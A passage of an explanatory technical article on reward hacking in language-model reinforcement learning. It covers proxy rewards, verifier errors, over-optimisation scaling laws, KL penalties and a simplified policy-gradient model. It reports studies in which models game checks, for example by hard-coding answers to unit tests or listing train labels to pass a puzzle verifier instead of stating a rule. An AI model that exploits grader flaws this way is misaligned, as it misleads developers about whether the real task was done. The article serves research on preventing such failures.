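# How reward-model ensembles and partial credit affect reward hacking in language-model training

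## Training a language model against an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, some procedure grades them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make highly graded answers more probable. Developers use it late in training, once the model can predict text and follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grade comes from a second network trained on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as running a program against tests. Both kinds of grade contain errors, which can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high grade by exploiting the errors while doing the intended task badly.

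The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is the score an output would get if someone could measure the intended objective exactly. The proxy reward $r(x,y)$ is the score that training actually uses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) formulates training as maximising the average proxy reward over prompts and sampled outputs, on the premise that the average true reward will rise with it.

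Researchers can't compute the true reward for most tasks, so they can't check that premise directly. Instead, they use the score from a stronger grader, called the gold reward, which is more accurate than the proxy but can still be wrong. Shang and colleagues trained policies against 13 reward models and evaluated the results with another that they had kept out of training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used a reward model larger than any they trained against. Because it had learned from the same data as the smaller ones and might share their errors, they also asked a separate language model which of two outputs was better.

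### Rewards learned from preferences

In RLHF, people compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

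$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which people chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, this amounts to minimising the loss

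$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one and grows when the order is wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the result. This is harmless with a single reward model, but it matters when combining several, because a score of 2 from one model may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

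The fit is far from perfect. On a benchmark of Reddit summaries, their reward models with 3 billion parameters agreed with the human choice on 71.4% of held-out pairs on average, and those with 220 million parameters on 65.8%. These figures are for outputs like those in the preference data, but training moves the policy towards outputs for which the reward model has seen fewer similar examples.

### Rewards from checks

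RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks an output against a test, a rule or a reference answer. The usual reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a mathematical example from Lambert, the task is to sum all primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with 77, ignoring everything before it. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which might check that a function for the $n$th Fibonacci number returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10.

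Other checks test the form of an output. Shang and colleagues use instructions such as "the response must start with a verb", which a short program can check. When a program can't check the output, developers can prompt a language model, called a judge, to grade it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a version in which each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those verdicts.

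Such checks are also proxies for the true reward, even for mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), defines a rate for each of the two kinds of error a verifier can make. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, $P(r=1 \mid r^*=0)$. The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, $P(r=0 \mid r^*=1)$.

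Rule-based answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. A checker that compares strings may treat "0.5" as wrong when the reference is "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the most common reasons for rejecting them were differences in language, formatting or notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that such errors make the policy less likely to produce behaviour that deserved reward.

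Unit tests err in the other direction, because a test suite covers only some of the inputs a program could meet. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about 3 tests each, for which another project had generated about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original tests and checked all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing those tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% of these programs were wrong. The rest show that failing a stricter suite does not prove a program wrong, because the stricter suite has faults too.

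Judges usually lean towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Even a perfect answer matcher rewards unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer, which matters if the developers care about reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes, an invalid method that yields the correct answer, 1/4. The researchers also tested stronger models on 32 problems that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. The rate of unsound solutions was 4 in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini, both models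 from 2025. Because the problems were selected this way, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Ye, Yu and colleagues had the language model Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 outputs from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It found flaws in 26.28% of the outputs with correct answers. In one training example, about a counterfeit coin, the solution begins by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which can establish nothing, but still ends with the correct number of weighings.

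Ye and colleagues put the gap into a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the policy reasons validly, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that invalid reasoning lands on the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the average proxy reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

If the goal is sound reasoning, the average true reward is just $\alpha$, and the second term is reward for luck or recall. Developers who care only whether answers are correct don't need to worry about that term. Developers therefore have to decide whether a lucky answer counts as an error before anyone can call a verifier accurate.

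### One step of training

Most training of this kind uses policy gradient methods, which repeat a short cycle. The policy samples several outputs for a prompt, and the reward model or verifier scores them. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which is the distance of the reward above or below the policy's average. Then it adjusts the parameters in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

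The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes output $y_i$ more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage $A_i$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average. In RLVR the most common is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and normalises their rewards within the group:

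$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two outputs in a group of eight pass the check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing output has about −0.58. If only one output passed, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

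If one of the two passing outputs is a false positive, its advantage is also +1.73, and the update makes it more probable just as it does the correct one. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If all eight outputs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning from the reward. This happens with nearly every group on a prompt that the policy almost never solves.

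Two other algorithms recur in the experiments. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) takes each output's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested it for RLHF in *Back to Basics*. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older standard, trains an additional network to predict future reward at each token and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far a single update can change a token's probability.

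### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

A proxy reward can also steer a model without any training. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy samples $n$ outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y)$$

Researchers like this method because it is simple and because $n$ controls how strongly they optimise the proxy. With $n=1$, the reward has no influence. With a large $n$, the system picks the highest-scoring of many outputs, so a wrong output with an inflated score is more likely to appear and be selected.

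To compare this with training, one needs a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they separate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the divergence for best-of-$n$ is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 3.2 for $n=64$, so best-of-$n$ stays fairly close to the original model even when $n$ is large.

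Training has no such built-in limit, and RLHF normally adds one by subtracting a penalty from the objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy incurs a penalty of about 0.23, so it needs at least that much extra reward to justify the change. The penalty restrains reward hacking by keeping the policy near outputs on which the reward model is more reliable, but it applies to good and bad changes alike. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move when the improvement is real. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many RLVR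 implementations set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty, and Lambert describes the same trend. Without the penalty, preventing reward hacking depends more on the design of the reward.

### Two ways of changing the reward

A developer can replace a single grader with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several graders into one reward. Ensembles are meant to prevent reward hacking, on the assumption that different graders make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, and in one variant the five differed in the random seed of their initial training on text. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Suppose four of the models score an off-topic reply at −1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at +2. A policy trained against the fifth model alone would drift towards off-topic replies. The average of the five scores is −0.4,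 which removes much of the incentive for such replies.

The other choice is whether to give partial credit to outputs that meet only some of the requirements. Suppose a prompt asks for a reply that starts with a verb and contains exactly three numbers. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a reply that follows both instructions and 0 to any other. A partial-credit reward, in the form Shang and colleagues tested, gives 0.5 for each instruction followed. If the goal is a reply that follows both, giving half a point for following one deliberately departs from the true reward, whereas an ensemble is meant to get closer to it.

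Partial credit addresses sparse reward, the shortage of successes to learn from. If the untrained policy follows both instructions once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight outputs would contain no success, and under an all-or-nothing reward those groups would give GRPO no training signal. If the policy already starts 40% of its replies with a verb and earns half a point for doing so, about 98% of groups would contain outputs with different rewards. Training could then begin at once, but it would first teach the policy to start with a verb.

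## Over-optimisation, reward hacking and stalling

Training against a proxy reward can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

In over-optimisation, the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the preference data, so the reward model learned to favour length. A policy that starts with one-sentence answers improves as they grow to a paragraph. Further training lengthens them to two pages, and the score keeps rising even though most readers would prefer the paragraph.

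In reward hacking, the policy exploits an error in the proxy reward to earn a high reward. For example, a program earns full reward if it gives the right answers for the three inputs in the Fibonacci tests described earlier and wrong answers for all others.

A policy stalls when it stops improving for a long time short of the full reward, without exploiting any flaw in the reward. For example, the earlier prompt asks for an opening verb and three numbers, with half a point for each requirement. The policy learns to start every reply with a verb, which earns 0.5, but then gets no better at the numbers for a very long time, even though a reply that did both would earn 1. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the policy producing mediocre outputs far more often than the best ones.

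Over-optimisation and reward hacking often occur together, because exploiting an error in the reward is a common reason for the true reward to start falling. Reward hacking can also occur without over-optimisation, as when a policy writes hard-coded programs from the start and so never makes any gains that it could later lose.

Many writers don't separate these failures. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists over-optimisation, misspecification, reward hacking and Goodhart's law as names for the same thing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for any case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor true performance. That definition is broad enough to include the stalled policy.

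When a policy is stuck on half marks, the remedy depends on whether it is hacking the reward or stalling. If it is hacking, the developers should correct the grader. If it is stalling, the grader may have awarded every half point correctly, in which case a more accurate grader would not help. The developers would have to change what half-finished outputs earn, or start from a policy that succeeds more often. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is a remedy for over-optimisation, but a stalled policy has no better checkpoint. One rough test is to score a fully correct output. If it earns more than the policy's current outputs, the problem is probably stalling.

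### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation, but measuring it would have taken too many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the gold-reward design, which replaces human judges with a "gold" reward model and treats its score as the truth. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

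Two simple curves fitted the results. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold reward was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it bends back down. Both numbers depend on the reward model, and each method has its own pair. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

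The peak of the best-of-$n$ curve is where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, so $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the gain there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen for easy arithmetic, with reward in standard deviations of the gold score:

| Outputs to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) |
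| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 16 outputs gives 90% of the possible gain, which is more than choosing from 22,000 gives. If a better reward model lowered $\beta$ to 0.2, the peak would move to about 1,400 outputs and rise to 1.25. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the curve to hold for very small changes to the policy.

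$\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model's parameter count grew. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with reward-model size. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

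Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL figure from one method is of little use for judging the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model also makes mistakes. In one of their examples, the prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 outputs was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The curves therefore measure the gap between two reward models. Gao and colleagues note that they leave out any further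 gap between the labels and what people really want.

### Later measurements

The same rise and fall occurs in quite different kinds of training. Direct alignment algorithms fit the policy to preference pairs without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the downturn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubric rewards. In a medical experiment, the gold score on a different set of health questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

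The location of the peak is harder to predict. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested models of three sizes from one family without a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. KL divergence grew steadily in the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models with no immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar divergences. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be too loose for another.

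Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their simplified model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

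$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

When $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, the policy could use the data better by moving further. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further gains nothing more from the comparisons and risks over-optimisation. The recommended limit on KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. $\log M$ fit that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, but fit the larger proxies less well. The returns are small under either fit, since even $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only a quarter between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled outputs that imitates KL-penalised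 training, without training a policy.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the curve restarts each time, splitting a run into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

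### Why selection favours errors

The proxy reward of an output is its true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + e$. Even if the errors average zero over all outputs, their average is positive among the outputs with the highest proxy rewards. This is because an output can get a high proxy reward by being good or by being overrated, and most of the highest-scoring outputs are a bit of both.

Suppose that the true reward and the error are independent, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 100 outputs then has a proxy reward of about 3.5 on average. Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of that is real:

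$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(r^*) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

When output quality and reward-model error have equal variances, half of the top-scoring output's lead over the average score is error. The output is about 1.8 better than average, and its score is also about 1.8 too high. Policy gradient training also favours overrated outputs, but more gradually, because they are more likely to have positive advantages. Ensembles aim to reduce the variance of the error.

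In this example, the true reward of the winner keeps rising with $n$, at half the speed of the proxy. Chance errors of this kind can therefore explain why the gold reward is lower than the proxy reward, but not why it starts to fall. For it to fall, the errors must either have a different distribution or be related to the true reward.

### Light tails, heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the outcome of optimising a proxy reward depends heavily on its largest errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true reward, the highest proxy rewards go to ordinary outputs with enormous errors. As selection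 for proxy reward strengthens, the true reward of the selected outputs first rises, then falls back to the original model's average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A KL penalty is meant to prevent this by penalising large changes to the policy. It can fail when errors have a heavy tail, because a very small change can then raise the proxy reward substantially. Suppose errors above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$ under the original model, and the policy shifts so that it produces an error above 1,000 once in a thousand outputs. This raises the average proxy reward by more than 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If the tail is light, with errors above $t$ having probability $e^{-t}$, the same shift has a KL divergence of about 0.99, because such errors are far rarer under the original model.

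Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies have almost the same true reward as the original. Training may never find such policies, however, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would grow together.

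The outlook is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises it without limit. But independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy scores outputs accurately except those within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to overrated middling outputs. Under extreme selection, the selected outputs are therefore no more than one standard deviation better than average.

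Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked roughly normal on text from a chat model, and a search for extreme inputs found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the search's best input 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, but it found no sign of heavy tails.

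Something else must therefore explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured, and both groups point to a dependence between the reward model's error and output quality. As the policy moves away from the outputs the reward model learned from, features such as length are no longer correlated with quality, and the outputs that score too high are also worse. A KL penalty can delay this but can't remove the cause.

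### Two formal definitions

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two rewards. Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. The proxy $r$ and the true reward $r^*$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi, r) < J(\pi', r) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, r^*) > J(\pi', r^*)$$

so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it puts cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, since the kitchen alone can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts.

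This proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic has a higher proxy reward than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten (1 against 0.9), but a lower true reward (1 against 1.9). Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Language models are random policies, so nearly every proxy for training them is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

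*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. A proxy is hackable if any policy that is optimal for it gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

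Suppose the base robot cleans each room with probability one half, or 1.5 rooms on average. The attic-only proxy has a correlation of 0.58 with the true reward. It is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic is optimal for it but scores 1, below the base robot's average. The proxy for attic and bedroom has a correlation of 0.82. It is not hackable, even with random policies, because every robot that is optimal for it cleans at least two rooms. Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on the base robot. If the base robot already cleaned 2.5 rooms on average, optimising the attic-and-bedroom proxy could make it stop cleaning the kitchen, and the proxy would be hackable.

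Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful for deciding whether to train at all, but it leaves out two of the failures that matter here. In the table above, choosing from 22,000 outputs is past the peak but still better than the original policy, so it is over-optimisation without reward hacking. The reward of half a point per instruction is not hackable either, even when training stops halfway, because the definition is based on optimal policies and all of them follow both instructions.

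The same work proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which rises much more steeply for outputs that the base policy almost never produces. In an RLHF experiment, training without a penalty reduced the gold reward from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. At their best settings, both penalties prevented this collapse but improved only slightly on the base policy, reaching 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with $\chi^2$. The difference between the two was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

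### The same failure with automatic checks

A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't make enormous errors, so heavy tails are not a concern, but policies can still exploit it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find the rule that separates them. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed each train's direction, as in "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label accepts both answers.

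To catch the lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again. A rule about colours still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only the original check, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort gave 83, and GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which the researchers presume had no RLVR training, gave none. These models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that RLVR is the cause. OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters and its version 3.1 are more closely matched. OLMo 3 gave no such answers, and version 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, gave 13.

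The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the stricter check with new names. In the copy trained on the original check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the stricter check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. Because the score on the stricter check did not fall, this is reward hacking without over-optimisation. The experiment covers one type of puzzle and one fairly small model.

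It also bears on a dispute that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes. Some argue that RLVR is robust to false positives and that any hacking comes from the model's earlier training, while others argue that RLVR amplifies hacking. Both of Helff and colleagues' copies had the same earlier training, so the reward must account for the difference between them, although the starting model may already have occasionally produced a list.

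The researchers could see the gap only because they had a second verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run does not help detect wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, and that average reward can rise while correctness falls. Its proposed correction therefore relies on correctness labels from audits of some of the outputs.

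## When an error in the reward harms and when it helps

A wrong score can ruin a training run, make no difference, or speed it up. The effect depends on how good the wrongly scored output is and how often the policy produces it. Shang and colleagues derived these effects from a simplified model of policy gradient training. The same model explains why a policy can stall on mediocre outputs even if every score is correct.

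### A simplified policy

The model has one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, a list of numbers that plays the part of a network's internal representation of the output. The policy computes a number called a logit for each output, the inner product $\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle$ of its features with the parameters. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

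$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\exp\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle}{\sum_{z} \exp\langle \phi(z), \theta \rangle}$$

Training follows the exact gradient of the average proxy reward $V$ in infinitely small steps. The gradient includes every possible output, so training involves no randomness. With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time in the model corresponds to about ten ordinary training steps.

Under these assumptions, the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

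$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle$$

where $A(y) = r(y) - V$ is the advantage. The first term is the output's own push. The sum is the spillover from other outputs, which is large when their features point in a similar direction. In the simplest case the feature vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. There is then no spillover, and the rate is just the output's probability times its advantage, $\pi(y)A(y)$.

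Training therefore changes a rare output's logit only slightly, however good the output is. The output's probability can fall even while its logit rises, because probabilities must add up to 1. An output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits.

### An example in which the best output loses ground

Suppose there are 81 outputs with orthonormal features. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2. The other 79 are bad, each with a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.01. If the grader scores everything correctly, the average reward at the start is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62, and the advantages of the best and mediocre outputs are 1.62 and 1.42.

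Suppose the grader makes one mistake and scores the mediocre output at −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best output has a positive advantage. The table compares the two cases. Growth is the initial rate of change in an output's probability, in percent per unit of time.

| Output | Push, all scores correct | Growth | Push, mediocre scored −1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.0162 | −3.8% | 0.0198 | +2.1% |
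| Mediocre | 0.284 | +23% | −0.004 | −0.3% |
| Each bad one | −0.0038 | −5.8% | −0.0002 | +0.1% |

With correct scores, training raises the mediocre output's logit almost 18 times as fast as the best output's, because the mediocre output is 20 times as probable and its advantage is only slightly smaller. The best output's probability therefore falls. With the wrong score, the best output's probability rises from the start.

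The error takes a while to help. With correct scores, the average true reward climbs to about 0.78 after 55 units of time and levels off just below 0.8. By then the best output's probability has dropped from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6,000. With the wrong score, the average true reward dips slightly at first and stays low for a long time. The best output's probability doesn't reach one half until about 50 units, and the policy overtakes the correctly graded one at about 57. A developer who stopped both runs at 40 units would conclude that the accurate grader was better.

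### Why the policy gets stuck

Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, training changes each output's probability only slowly, because the mediocre output has an advantage close to zero and the others have very low probabilities.

Researchers knew of this problem before Shang and colleagues. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that softmax policies are unavoidably sensitive to their starting point, an effect they called the softmax gravity well. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes how training first moves towards a suboptimal choice and then slows down, and notes that the probability of the best choice may even fall. According to Shang and colleagues, the 2020 analysis showed that a policy already concentrated on a mediocre output takes a long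 time to leave it. The analysis did not establish when a policy becomes this concentrated, or to what degree.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, attribute the trap to the bad outputs, which keep the average reward below the mediocre output's reward and so give the mediocre output a positive advantage. In one example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Policy gradient moves towards the output with reward 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

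They also give a condition for escape. Near the mediocre output, the best output's logit rises faster than the mediocre one's only if

$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{bad})} \geq \frac{r_{\text{med}} - r_{\text{bad}}}{2\,(r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{med}})}$$

With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the right-hand side is 4.5, so the best output must become 4.5 times as probable as all the bad ones combined. In the example with 81 outputs, that ratio starts at 1/79. The ratio rises extremely slowly because each bad output is as rare as the best one and gets a similarly small update. In the equations, the best output's probability falls below $10^{-70}$ before the ratio reaches 4.5, so no real training run would reach that point.

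The large number of bad outputs makes this case extreme. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves a related result, that in some problems the number of steps needed to leave a suboptimal region grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs. A language model has a vast number of possible outputs, but its situation is considerably different because many of them resemble one another.

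### Five kinds of error

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors into five kinds by how they affect the growth of the true reward. All five follow from the rule that an output's push is its probability times its advantage.

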